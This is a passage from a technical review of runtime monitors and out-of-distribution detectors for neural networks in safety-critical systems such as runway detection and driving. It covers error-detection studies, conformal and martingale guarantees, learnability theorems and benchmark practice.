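A monitor that rejected images at random would score about 20% in the last column, because that is the network's overall error rate. The domain and OOD monitors scored only slightly higher, and with 2,212 test images a gap of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The out-of-model-scope monitor did clearly better than random rejection. The network was right on 78% of the images outside the permitted flight conditions and 80% of those inside, so for this network and test set, being outside the domain was almost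 no help in predicting whether the output was wrong.

Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other, since a combination catches nearly as many errors as its members' separate totals added together, but errors caught by random rejection would add up in much the same way. Together, the three monitors rejected 408 of every 1,000 images and caught 97 errors, while rejecting 408 images at random would catch about 82.

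The results changed when the researchers corrupted the images with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. In heavy fog, the network still gave the right output for 71% of the images. The OOD monitor rejected 96% of the errors but also 94% of the correct outputs, so its alarms detected the fog but barely helped to distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones. Under heavy electronic noise, the network was wrong on most images, so the OOD monitor's blanket rejection was close to the right decision.

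Under the same noise, the out-of-model-scope monitor caught only 6% of the errors and rejected 46% of the few correct outputs. Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor tied to the network is sensitive to whatever disturbs the network, which is why they put this monitor last in the series. Another likely reason it missed so many errors is that it examines only the runways the network detects, so it has nothing to check when the network finds none. The noise results support putting it last, but the fog results show that this order can have serious drawbacks.

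### Failure detection across many kinds of change

The runway study used one network and one monitor of each type. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) made a much broader comparison in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They found that four research fields all claimed to detect a classifier's failures, but each used its own tests and rarely compared its methods with the others'. OOD researchers tested almost exclusively on new categories, while most of the other fields used almost exclusively ordinary images.

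Jaeger and colleagues scored every method by the errors among the images it accepts, using a measure called AURC, where lower is better. They sort the images from most to least confident according to the monitor, accept them one at a time, record the error rate among the accepted images after each step, and average these rates. If the network's answers for four images, in that order, are right, right, wrong and right, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average about 0.15. Putting the wrong one last would lower the average to about 0.06. AURC also improves if the network itself makes fewer errors. This matters because some methods alter the network, and one that introduced new, easily detected errors could otherwise appear to be an improvement.

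The tests covered six datasets, including tissue samples and photographs from wildlife cameras. They included ordinary images, corrupted images, new subtypes of known categories (such as kinds of ape missing from the training data), and entirely new categories. No method from the literature beat simple softmax scores across this range.

The next table compares softmax confidence with the Mahalanobis distance for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The figures are AURC in thousandths. They are high in the last three rows because every image from a new category counts as an error.

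| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New subtypes of known categories | 70.0 | 158 |
| New categories from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New categories from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

On this type of network, softmax confidence did better than the Mahalanobis distance in all twelve tests without new categories across the six datasets. The Mahalanobis distance did better in most tests with new categories. This fits the argument of Guérin and colleagues, since a new category is the one case in which the output for an unfamiliar input is wrong by definition.

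Rounding may also have caused many earlier comparisons to underrate softmax confidence. When a network is very confident, a computer can round the largest probability to exactly 1, so the monitor can no longer rank those images. Jaeger and colleagues point out that 32-bit numbers are the default. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for detecting the vision transformer's errors on CIFAR-10 from 0.86 to 0.95.

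### Can a classifier recognise foreign data at all?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a different criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They accept that detecting foreign data is a legitimate aim but argue that a classifier's activations and outputs are the wrong tools for it. Activations show whether the network's internal representation of an input is unusual, and outputs show whether the choice of label is uncertain, but neither establishes whether the input came from a different source.

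In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its training had not required it to learn the difference between dogs and cats, so its activations for the two largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Larger networks reduce this problem but don't remove it. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of both familiar and foreign images, which gave it information that no real monitor has. Even with the largest network they tried, which had learned from images collected across the internet, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below perfect on a difficult set of new categories. Real monitors did worse, partly because most of the directions in which activations vary are irrelevant to the task. Keeping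 only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. But the best directions for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing which foreign inputs will arrive.

Output scores had a different weakness. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network is reasonably uncertain which one to name. Softmax confidence and similar scores could hardly distinguish these photographs from foreign ones, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Such scores missed more than 60% of foreign images when set to accept 95% of familiar ones, averaged over 14 networks and several foreign datasets. For a language model that classifies pairs of sentences, output scores missed more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets.

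Failing to flag a dog is bad by either standard, because the network has no correct label for it. Flagging a cluttered but familiar photograph is a false alarm in an OOD test, but it is useful if the network named the wrong object. Output scores respond to how hard an input is to label, which is closer to what Guérin and colleagues want to measure.

The criticism also applies to density models, which estimate how common an input is. Suppose familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign data one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction and reaches an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, in effect flags the largest values and reaches about 0.92. The ideal score is the ratio p(x | foreign)/p(x), which can't be computed from even a perfect p(x) without some knowledge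 of the foreign data.

Measures of disagreement, such as those from ensembles, have a related problem. As the amount of familiar training data grows, the plausible versions of a network become more alike, so they disagree less, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. In a test by Li and colleagues, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as this data grew.

### Learning from unusual examples and known errors

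One remedy is outlier exposure, which trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on unusual examples. In tests by Li and colleagues, it improved detection on most datasets with new categories, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar categories, because the network had learned to be less confident on images it could otherwise have classified correctly.

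Adding a category for "anything else" works only if the unfamiliar inputs met in operation resemble the examples used to train that category. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Learning from the network's errors has a similar limit. ConfidNet, which Jaeger and colleagues tested, adds a component to the classifier that learns to estimate the probability the classifier gives to the true category. Its AURC was better than that of softmax confidence on ordinary tissue samples (5.0 thousandths compared with 10.1) but worse on ordinary wildlife photographs (143 compared with 62). A developer who had tested ConfidNet only on tissue would have had no reason to expect the worse result on wildlife.

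### Reasons to refuse unfamiliar inputs anyway

Labelled datasets make errors easy to count, as Guérin and colleagues say, but only in conditions that somebody has already photographed and labelled. In the opening example, 100 unfamiliar inputs produced 30 errors, but another 100, from a kind of weather that nobody recorded, might produce 90. A developer can't estimate that number in advance, but a check on altitude or brightness can still show that the conditions are new.

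A separate reason to reject unfamiliar inputs is that the evidence for a system's approval covers only its operational design domain. Dario and colleagues argue that images from outside the domain should never reach the network, and they treat any correct answers there as outside the network's scope. Under this rule, the 70 correct answers in the opening example would not count as a loss if the unfamiliar inputs lay outside the domain. The runway network's 78% accuracy outside its domain doesn't refute the argument, because nobody had verified that accuracy before the flight. The argument is weaker for unusual images inside the domain, where the system is supposed to work and every needless rejection discards a correct answer. Dario and colleagues accept such rejections for corrupted images because they expect those images to be rare.

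Supporters of OOD detection can also cite ConfidNet to argue that a monitor fitted to known errors may miss new ones. This objection doesn't apply directly to the monitors Guérin and colleagues study, which learn from normal data and are exposed to errors only in the test. But the developer uses that test to choose a monitor, so the choice depends on which errors the test happens to include.

The evidence so far suggests that developers should count errors wherever they have labels, because a monitor can do well at OOD detection and still miss errors and reject inputs needlessly. Rejecting inputs from untested conditions is still reasonable where labels are missing or approval requires it, but developers should describe this as a precaution rather than as error detection.

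### An experiment for a given system

For a particular system, a developer can measure how closely unusual inputs and wrong outputs coincide:

1. Collect labelled inputs from normal operation and from several kinds of unusual condition, such as fog, a dirty lens and unfamiliar objects.
2. Run the network and compare its error rate on the inputs that the monitor flags with its error rate on those it accepts.
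3. Hold back one kind of unusual condition, set the threshold without it, and measure both error rates on the condition held back. Repeat this for every kind.

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) studied the third step using 24 combinations of dataset, network and monitor. They treated each of nine threats in turn as the target and set the threshold on four collections: familiar images alone, familiar images with the target threat, familiar images with the other eight threats, and all of these together. Comparing the results with and without the target threat shows how much a monitor depends on knowing the threat in advance. Like Guérin and colleagues, they count a rejection as correct only if the network was wrong.

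In early trials, Dang and colleagues chose thresholds that maximised the F1 score, which balances the share of errors caught against the share of rejections that are justified. In 116 of 864 runs, the resulting monitor rejected every image. They attribute this to a heavy imbalance between right and wrong predictions in the data used to set the threshold, and they tried rebalancing the data and using another measure.

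The test also needs enough cases. With 30 errors among 100 flagged inputs, the true error rate is probably between about 21% and 39%, clearly above the 5% for familiar inputs. Images of the same runway resemble one another, so a hundred images of one runway provide much less evidence than one image each of a hundred runways. For this reason, Dario and colleagues kept all images of each runway together when they divided their data.

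A useful baseline for an OOD monitor is a threshold on the network's own confidence, set to reject the same number of inputs as the monitor. If the monitor catches more errors than this baseline, including in conditions held back from tuning, its alarms are useful warnings of error. If it catches no more, the only reason to keep it is to detect conditions that the system must refuse regardless of the network's answer.

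## What can be guaranteed about a monitor?

A developer might want to guarantee that a monitor rarely flags acceptable inputs and rarely misses abnormal ones. Normal data can support the first guarantee, because every false alarm is a normal case and the developer has plenty of those to measure. The second guarantee concerns cases that nobody has collected, so it depends on an assumption about what abnormal data look like, and normal data alone can't confirm that assumption. This matters because even a verified fallback can't help if the monitor misses the input that should trigger it.

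### A limit on false alarms

One way to limit false alarms is to assume that a unit's activations follow a bell curve and set the monitor's limits three standard deviations from the average. About 99.7% of normal values then lie within the limits, so the monitor flags about 0.3% of normal inputs. Real activations may not follow a bell curve, and Cheng and colleagues suggest using Chebyshev's inequality, which is more cautious. It holds for any distribution with a finite standard deviation, but it guarantees only that at least 1 − 1/k² of values lie within k standard deviations of the average, or about 89% for three standard deviations. Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of 0.3% would require limits about 18 standard deviations from the average, and a monitor with limits that wide would accept almost any input.

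Conformal anomaly detection needs no such assumption because it uses only the order of the scores. The developer first computes the scores of n normal calibration cases. For a new case with score s, the monitor then computes a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as s) / (n + 1).

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and one of them scores higher than the new case. Then p = (1 + 1)/100 = 0.02. If the monitor flags every case with p ≤ 0.05, a normal case has at most a 5% chance of causing an alarm. The proof is short:

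1. Rank the new score and the 99 calibration scores together, from highest to lowest.
2. If the new case is normal, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks.
3. Without ties, p is the new case's rank divided by 100, so p ≤ 0.05 only for ranks 1 to 5.
4. The chance of getting one of these ranks is 5/100. Ties can only raise p, so they can't add false alarms.

The second step assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. This holds for independent cases from the same source, but not if the calibration images are from summer and the new images are from winter. Training images are also unsuitable for calibration, because an autoencoder usually reconstructs them better than new images, so new normal images would look too abnormal.

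The proof works for any score. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* uses the reconstruction error of an autoencoder and the distance from the centre of a Deep SVDD sphere. One variant gives more weight to reconstruction error in the parts of the image that affect the monitored network's output. Even random scores would satisfy the guarantee, but a monitor that used them would flag only 5% of abnormal cases, the same rate as for normal ones.

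The guarantee has practical limits too. The smallest p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration cases. At ten frames a second, even a rate of 1% means a false alarm every ten seconds on average. The 5% false alarm rate is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With any one set of 99 cases, the true rate typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points, and with 999 cases by about 0.7 points.

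### Test martingales

A test martingale combines the p-values from a stream of inputs and limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole stream. It works like a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the p-values will be small. Each new p-value multiplies the capital by

ε·p^(ε−1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1.

With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the capital from 1 to 125.

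For normal data, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average factor is ∫₀¹ ε·p^(ε−1) dp = 1. If the monitor raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100, the chance that it ever does so on normal data is at most 1%, however long the stream. To see why, imagine many gamblers who each start with a capital of 1 and stop on reaching 100. Their average capital stays at 1 because every bet is fair. Nobody's capital can be negative, so if more than 1% of them reached 100, their capital alone would push the average above 1.

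Each bet must be fair given all the earlier p-values. The monitor can ensure this by adding each new score to the calibration set after ranking it. If the calibration set stays fixed, a chance error in it affects every bet in the same way, and the 1% limit is no longer exact. But when new scores are added after a lasting change, scores from the new conditions gradually accumulate in the calibration set, so they may no longer rank as unusual by the time the capital would have reached 100.

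Koutsoukos averages the capital over all values of ε, so the developer doesn't have to choose one. But the formula for p there omits the two added 1s. An input that scores higher than every calibration case then has a p-value of 0, which makes the capital infinite unless the program sets a minimum p-value. One extreme but normal frame could therefore cause an alarm.

### Why video frames break the assumption

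Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable, because each one closely resembles the one before. Suppose a car enters a tunnel, and tunnels are normal but rare enough that each frame has a p-value of 0.02. With ε = 0.5, each frame multiplies the capital by about 3.5. After four frames, or 0.4 seconds at ten frames a second, the capital is 156 and the monitor raises an alarm, because it has counted one unusual scene as four independent pieces of evidence. Koutsoukos notes that on such streams the martingale keeps growing even when the data are normal.

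One of Koutsoukos's remedies is to compute the martingale only over a short sliding window, assuming that frames within it differ mainly by random noise. This stops the capital from growing without limit, but it doesn't restore the 1% guarantee. In the tunnel example, a window of four frames would still cause an alarm.

The other remedy uses a variational autoencoder, which can produce many slightly different reconstructions of one frame. The monitor computes a p-value for each and combines them into a martingale for that frame. Koutsoukos treats these p-values as independent. But if a normal frame is hard to reconstruct, all its reconstructions will probably have large errors. A second test adds up the martingale values over time, and the developer tunes its alarm threshold on recorded data.

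A version of the second method reached an AUROC of about 0.85 on airport images, with people as the unknown category. This shows the score is useful, but the test used individual images, so it doesn't measure how often the monitor would raise false alarms on video.

A developer can recover an exact guarantee by treating each drive as one case. The developer records the highest score from each of 99 normal drives, and the monitor raises an alarm in a new drive as soon as any frame's score exceeds all 99. If the drives are exchangeable, then by the proof above, at most 1% of normal drives will have a false alarm, however similar the frames within a drive are. But the developer needs 99 drives for calibration, and the monitor will miss more abnormal frames because the threshold is high.

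The 2025 monitor by Lin and colleagues predicts danger and readjusts its safety allowance after every step, so its long-run guarantee holds without exchangeability. It can readjust because the vehicle's next position soon shows whether the prediction was wrong. An OOD detector gets no such feedback on whether the last frame was abnormal.

### Why misses have no general limit

No monitor can detect every kind of abnormal data. According to a theorem in *GradPCA* (2025), for any out-of-distribution detector and any normal data, there is a distribution of abnormal data on which the detector does no better than guessing. This is because every useful monitor accepts some inputs, and if all the abnormal cases are among them, it misses every one.

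The developer can limit misses for one kind of abnormal input by collecting examples of it. With 99 images of fog, for example, they can set the threshold at the fifth-lowest fog score and flag every image with that score or higher. By the same ranking argument, the monitor will miss at most 5% of new fog images, provided they are exchangeable with the 99. The limit doesn't apply to other kinds of abnormal input, such as snow. The monitor may also raise many false alarms, because the threshold now depends on the fog images and not on the normal ones.

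Some monitors fail because they learn the wrong features. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that a detector trained without labels will fail if the information it learns is independent of the information that determines the labels. Suppose a network sorts screws by the direction of their thread, and its monitor has learned only their length and colour. The monitor will not flag a screw with a new type of thread.

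### When OOD detection can be learned

These arguments leave open whether reasonable restrictions on the data would make a general guarantee possible. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), ask when a training method that uses only normal data will approach the best possible monitor as the data grow. They require it to do so at a known rate for every combination of normal and abnormal data under consideration. If a share α of inputs is abnormal, a monitor's overall error rate is

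R = (1 − α) × false alarm rate + α × miss rate.

For classifiers, Fang and colleagues also count wrong labels on normal inputs, but the argument is the same.

They first show that overlap between normal and abnormal data makes learning impossible under broad conditions. Suppose normal data are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 2, and abnormal data are spread evenly from 1 to 3. Half of each group lies between 1 and 2, where no monitor can separate them. If 10% of inputs are abnormal, the best monitor accepts this range and has an error rate of 0.1 × 50% = 5%. If 90% are abnormal, the same monitor has an error rate of 45%, while rejecting the range would lower it to 5%. Training uses no abnormal data, so it can't determine what share of inputs will be abnormal, or therefore which monitor is better.

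Fang and colleagues express this as a necessary condition for learning:

lowest possible R = (1 − α) × lowest possible false alarm rate + α × lowest possible miss rate, for every α.

The right side is 0 in the example, because accepting everything avoids all false alarms and rejecting everything avoids all misses. But no monitor does both, and at α = 0.5 the lowest possible error rate is 25%, so the condition fails.

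Removing the overlap between normal and abnormal inputs is not enough to guarantee that a monitor can learn to tell them apart from normal examples. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and all of them are normal except one, x. However many normal examples the method sees, x could still be almost any number it has not seen. If the monitor accepts unseen numbers, it will accept x and miss every abnormal case. If it rejects them, it will reject nearly all new normal cases.

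*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses monitors of this kind, which accept every number between 0 and 1 except one, to disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They had conjectured that OOD detection is learnable if a perfect monitor exists and the set of candidate monitors has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the candidates can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is enough for ordinary learning from examples of both normal and abnormal data, but these monitors have a VC dimension of 1 and still can't be learned from normal data alone.

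Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that, if the only assumption is that normal and abnormal data don't overlap, no training method can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α). With 10% abnormal inputs, this bound is 9%, while a monitor that never raises an alarm has an error rate of 10%.

Fang and colleagues extend the impossibility results to AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). Normal data may therefore be insufficient to determine which inputs should score higher, let alone where to set the threshold.

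### Assumptions that make learning possible

Fang and colleagues also identify cases in which learning is possible:

- **Finitely many possible inputs.** If normal and abnormal data don't overlap, a large enough network can learn to separate them. Digital images technically qualify, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 brightness levels has 256^150,528 possible versions, so this result gives no practical assurance.
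- **Finitely many possible normal distributions.** For each one, some single monitor must come close to both the lowest false alarm rate and the lowest miss rate, whichever abnormal data arrive. If the inputs have bounded values, this condition is both necessary and sufficient.
- **Limited density.** Over a bounded region, the combined density of normal and abnormal data must stay between fixed positive limits. The candidate monitors must include a perfect one and not be too complex.
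- **A known gap.** All abnormal inputs must lie more than a distance τ from all normal ones. For inputs in a closed and bounded region, the nearest-neighbour method of Sun and colleagues then approaches the best possible result, provided the normal categories are themselves learnable.

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two levels of guarantee. Under the weaker guarantee, the method eventually reaches the desired accuracy, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it needs. Under the stronger guarantee, a fixed number of examples is enough for all the data covered by the assumption. The table gives their results for data without overlap.

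| Further assumption | Weaker guarantee | Stronger guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known gap τ | Yes | If the normal region has a known maximum size |
| Density of normal or abnormal data changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | If the normal region has a known maximum size |
| The normal region is convex (has no dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
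| The normal region is convex and the data have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

If the gap τ between normal and abnormal inputs is known, a monitor can accept every input within τ of a training example. It can't miss an abnormal input, because all of them are further away. Suppose normal data are spread evenly from 0 to 10, τ is 1, and the training examples are 2, 4.5 and 9. The monitor accepts 1 to 3, 3.5 to 5.5 and 8 to 10. It rejects the rest of the normal range, so its false alarm rate is 40%. More training examples would cover more of that range.

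The method becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. Dividing the normal region into cells of width 1 gives 10 cells in one dimension, 100 in two and 10²⁰ in twenty, and the monitor needs examples near all of them. The guarantee also fails if the true gap is smaller than τ, and the developer can't measure the gap without abnormal data. Fang and colleagues expect the gap to exist when abnormal images differ clearly in content and style. They warn that similar collections, such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, may overlap in a way that makes detection unlearnable.

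*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of learning a category from positive examples alone. A cautious learner accepts only the inputs that every candidate rule consistent with the examples would accept. The paper cites an older result that the category can be learned from a fixed number of examples exactly when the intersections of the candidate rules have a finite VC dimension. Boxes satisfy this condition because the intersection of two boxes is another box. Rules that accept everything on one side of a straight line do not, because their intersections can form polygons with any number of sides.

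The new result is that a learner that must choose one of the original rules can succeed only under a stricter condition, and in some cases only if it chooses partly at random.

### What proofs about activation monitors cover

The result on boxes applies to monitors that record the range of each unit's activations. Suppose a developer draws a box around the activations of 50,000 calibration images in a layer of 84 units. A new image falls outside the box only if it has the highest or lowest value of all 50,001 images for at least one unit. At most 168 images can do so, two for each unit, so if the images are exchangeable, the chance of a false alarm is at most 168/50,001, or 0.34%. If the true normal region is also a box, the monitor never misses an abnormal input, because its box lies inside the true one. The normal region is not a box when the activations form separate clusters.

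*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* gives a different guarantee, which doesn't depend on how the data are distributed. The method was designed to reduce false alarms caused by slight changes in the input, such as a change in lighting. The developer chooses a tolerance Δ and calculates how far each unit's activation could move if every value in a training input changed by up to Δ. The monitor accepts that whole range, so an input that differs from a training input by at most Δ in each value never raises an alarm.

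Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and a training input is (0.5, 0.3), so the activation is 0.7. If each input value can vary by up to Δ = 0.1, the activation can be anywhere from 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 to 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. The monitor records this range instead of the single value. For on/off patterns, if the range includes values on both sides of the unit's threshold, the monitor accepts both 0 and 1 for that unit.

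The proof guarantees that the monitor will not raise an alarm for an input if each of its values is within Δ of the corresponding value in a single training input. The developer can apply the tolerance to the activations of an earlier layer instead of to the pixels. In a laboratory test with a small vehicle on a track, this reduced the false alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%. The monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice about as often as before, but the proof does not guarantee these detection rates.

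The proof does not limit misses. A monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it, and some monitors in the test had no false alarms but raised few warnings. The proof also covers few new normal images if Δ applies to pixels, because two photographs of the same road rarely match closely at every pixel. The guarantee can even help an attacker, since a harmful change to a training image is certain to pass if it stays within Δ. More generally, guarantees against natural shift do not cover an attacker who knows the monitor and can search for harmful inputs that it accepts.

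Developers can guarantee a limit on an activation monitor's misses if they define failure by the output alone. In a method described by Cheng and colleagues, the developer draws a box around a layer's activations, then verifies that no point in the box can lead to an unsafe output. Suppose a steering angle is 3a − 2b degrees, where the activation a lies between 0 and 2 and b lies between 0 and 1. The angle must then lie between −2 and 6 degrees. If unsafe means more than 10 degrees, every unsafe output must come from activations outside the box, which the monitor flags. Like the Lyapunov proof for NASA's second flight controller, this guarantee covers the calculation but not a fault in the processor. It also doesn't ensure that the angle is right for the road, because an angle of 5 degrees is within the limit but could still steer the car into a ditch.

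## Do test scores predict how a monitor performs in operation?

A monitor that does well in tests can still raise mostly false alarms in operation, where abnormal frames are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of abnormal frames and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones, which would be an excellent result in most published tests. If it processes a million frames, of which 100 are abnormal, it catches 95 of those but also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 normal frames. Only 95 of its 50,090 alarms are correct, or about one in 527.

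At 30 frames a second, a million frames take just over nine hours, and the monitor raises about 5,400 false alarms an hour, or three every two seconds. No operator could check them all, and a fallback that responded to each one would keep the network out of use almost all the time. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 frames.

Some common measures hide this problem. Accuracy, the share of frames classified correctly, is about 99.99% for a monitor that never raises an alarm, but only about 95% for the monitor in the example. Ferreira and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead on unbalanced data, and they consider the area under the precision–recall curve more suitable than AUROC when one class is much rarer. This curve shows what share of the alarms is justified at each level of detection, but it depends on the proportion of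 abnormal cases in the test. If half of the test frames were abnormal, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

### Three alarms in a row

One way to reduce false alarms is to react only to three alarms in a row. If frames were independent, the probability that three normal frames would all cause alarms would be 0.05³, or 0.0125%, which would leave about 13 false alarms an hour. The monitor would flag three abnormal frames in a row with a probability of 0.95³, or about 86%.

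But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. Suppose that after a false alarm, the next frame also triggers one 90% of the time. The monitor still flags 5% of normal frames, but the flags come in runs averaging ten frames, which makes about 540 runs an hour. Of these, 81% last at least three frames, so the rule leaves about 437 false alarms an hour instead of 13.

Misses also persist from one frame to the next. If a monitor accepts a picture of an overturned truck, it will probably accept the next picture of the same truck, so the 86% is unreliable too. A developer can measure the effect of such a rule only on recordings that keep the frames in order, but most OOD benchmarks consist of unrelated photographs.

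### How OOD benchmarks choose their images

*What Remains OOD?* (2026) notes that researchers commonly choose the normal and abnormal data for these benchmarks in advance and compare methods on those data.

OpenOOD is the most widely used benchmark of this kind. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to nearly 40 methods and to large photographs, because papers on OOD detection had used inconsistent datasets and sometimes faulty procedures. In the largest test, the normal data are 45,000 photographs from the validation set of ImageNet-1K, which covers 1,000 categories. The abnormal data are images of things outside these categories, taken from five public collections. Because public collections often overlap, the team removed 1,203 images from one abnormal collection and 1,305 from another for the smaller CIFAR tests.

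OpenOOD divides the abnormal data into "near" and "far". For CIFAR-10, it divides them by content, counting photographs of other objects as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet's categories are too varied for that, so Zhang and colleagues checked which datasets existing detectors did poorly on and called those near. Near data for ImageNet are therefore harder partly by definition, and a new kind of monitor might do poorly on different datasets.

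### Current results

*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares twelve methods on OpenOOD's ImageNet test, using a small image transformer called Swin-T. The table shows false positive rates in percent for five of the methods, and lower is better. The first two image collections are near the training data, and the other three are far from it.

| Method | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | Average |
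|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNS (the paper's own) | 70.0 | 41.9 | 15.2 | 42.9 | 25.7 | 39.2 |
| RMDS++ (a relative of the Mahalanobis distance) | 84.1 | 51.1 | 12.1 | 40.7 | 29.6 | 43.5 |
| GEN (a form of output entropy) | 79.2 | 48.0 | 20.5 | 44.6 | 32.7 | 45.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.4 | 59.3 | 31.9 | 39.7 | 39.6 | 51.6 |
| Softmax confidence | 80.9 | 61.2 | 37.3 | 60.9 | 49.3 | 57.9 |

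The ranking of methods depends on which abnormal data is used. RMDS++ is the best of the twelve methods on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photos, but does worse than plain softmax confidence on SSB-hard. The nearest-neighbour method ranks first on textures and ninth on SSB-hard. Another published method, ASH, had an average AUROC of 0.45 on this network, which is worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues also found in 2023 that no method was best on every dataset.

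The paper claims that VNS achieves the best results on this benchmark, but that is hard to confirm. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026), published three months later, compares its method with nine others on the same collections, but only two of those nine are among the twelve above. The two 2026 papers therefore do not establish which method is best overall.

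Papers use both versions of FPR95. OpenOOD fixes the detection rate at 95%, while *Mitigating Simplicity Bias* fixes the false alarm rate at 5%, the rate that produced 5,400 false alarms an hour. A method could score well on the second version and still be useless on a continuous video stream.

AUROC can mislead even more, because it includes thresholds that no real system would use. In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) measured the entropy of a classifier's output on CIFAR-10 images and on house numbers. Entropy separated the two with an AUROC of 0.836, but at a false alarm rate of 1% it caught only 2.8% of the house numbers, because some ordinary CIFAR-10 images are difficult and also produce uncertain outputs.

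### Altered images of familiar things

In OpenOOD's standard test, all the abnormal images come from new categories. The "full-spectrum" version adds blurred, restyled and otherwise altered photographs of familiar categories, and counts them as normal. If a photograph of a dog is blurred, for example, the monitor should accept it and the network should still identify the dog. Zhang and colleagues report that all current methods have significant difficulty with this version.

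The runway study counted rejecting a foggy image as a success if the network was wrong. In the full-spectrum test, rejecting an altered image always counts as a false alarm, even if the network was wrong. A monitor tuned for a high full-spectrum score could therefore accept the foggy images that it should reject in the runway system.

Newer benchmarks also change where the images come from and which models are tested. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) introduces a benchmark that draws both normal and abnormal images from ImageNet's validation set, so a monitor can't separate them by incidental differences in how two collections were made. *What Remains OOD?* describes OODBench, which tests vision–language models on 40,000 pairs, each combining an unusual image with a familiar category. Its questions cover whether an object is present, how many there are and what follows logically. These models have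 learned from huge collections of images and text, so it is harder to tell which inputs are new to them.

### Tuning on the test anomalies

Most monitors have settings, such as a temperature or the choice of layer. Zhang and colleagues name four earlier papers that chose these settings using the test images, including the abnormal ones. One is the 2018 paper that introduced the Mahalanobis score for activations.

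Chance alone can make such results look too good. Suppose a developer tries 20 unrelated versions of a monitor, each of which would catch 60% of abnormal images in the long run. On a test with 100 abnormal images, the best of the 20 will typically catch about 69. A larger test reduces this effect but doesn't solve the more serious problem, which is that the developer has adapted the monitor to anomalies that nobody would have before operation.

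OpenOOD now provides separate abnormal images for tuning, from categories that do not appear among the test anomalies. In its first version, abnormal training images shared categories with the test images, which turned the task into ordinary classification. The tuning images for ImageNet still come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the five test collections, so the two sets may share a photographic style even though their categories differ. A stricter check is to hold back a whole kind of anomaly, as Dang and colleagues did with their nine threats.

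### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Even a perfect benchmark of this kind would measure only how well a monitor classifies images, not what its alarms do to the machine. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures of those effects. The evaluator first assigns a safety value S and a mission value M to what happens after each output. S is low if someone gets hurt, and M is low if the machine fails to do its job. The measures are averages over all test cases:

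- Safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it.
- Residual hazard = S with a perfect network − S with the monitor.
- Availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it.

The table applies them to five hypothetical situations for a car whose monitor responds to an alarm by braking. A perfect network would give S = 1 in all five situations.

| Situation | S without monitor | S with monitor | M without monitor | M with monitor |
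|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network right, no alarm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Network misses a pedestrian, alarm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
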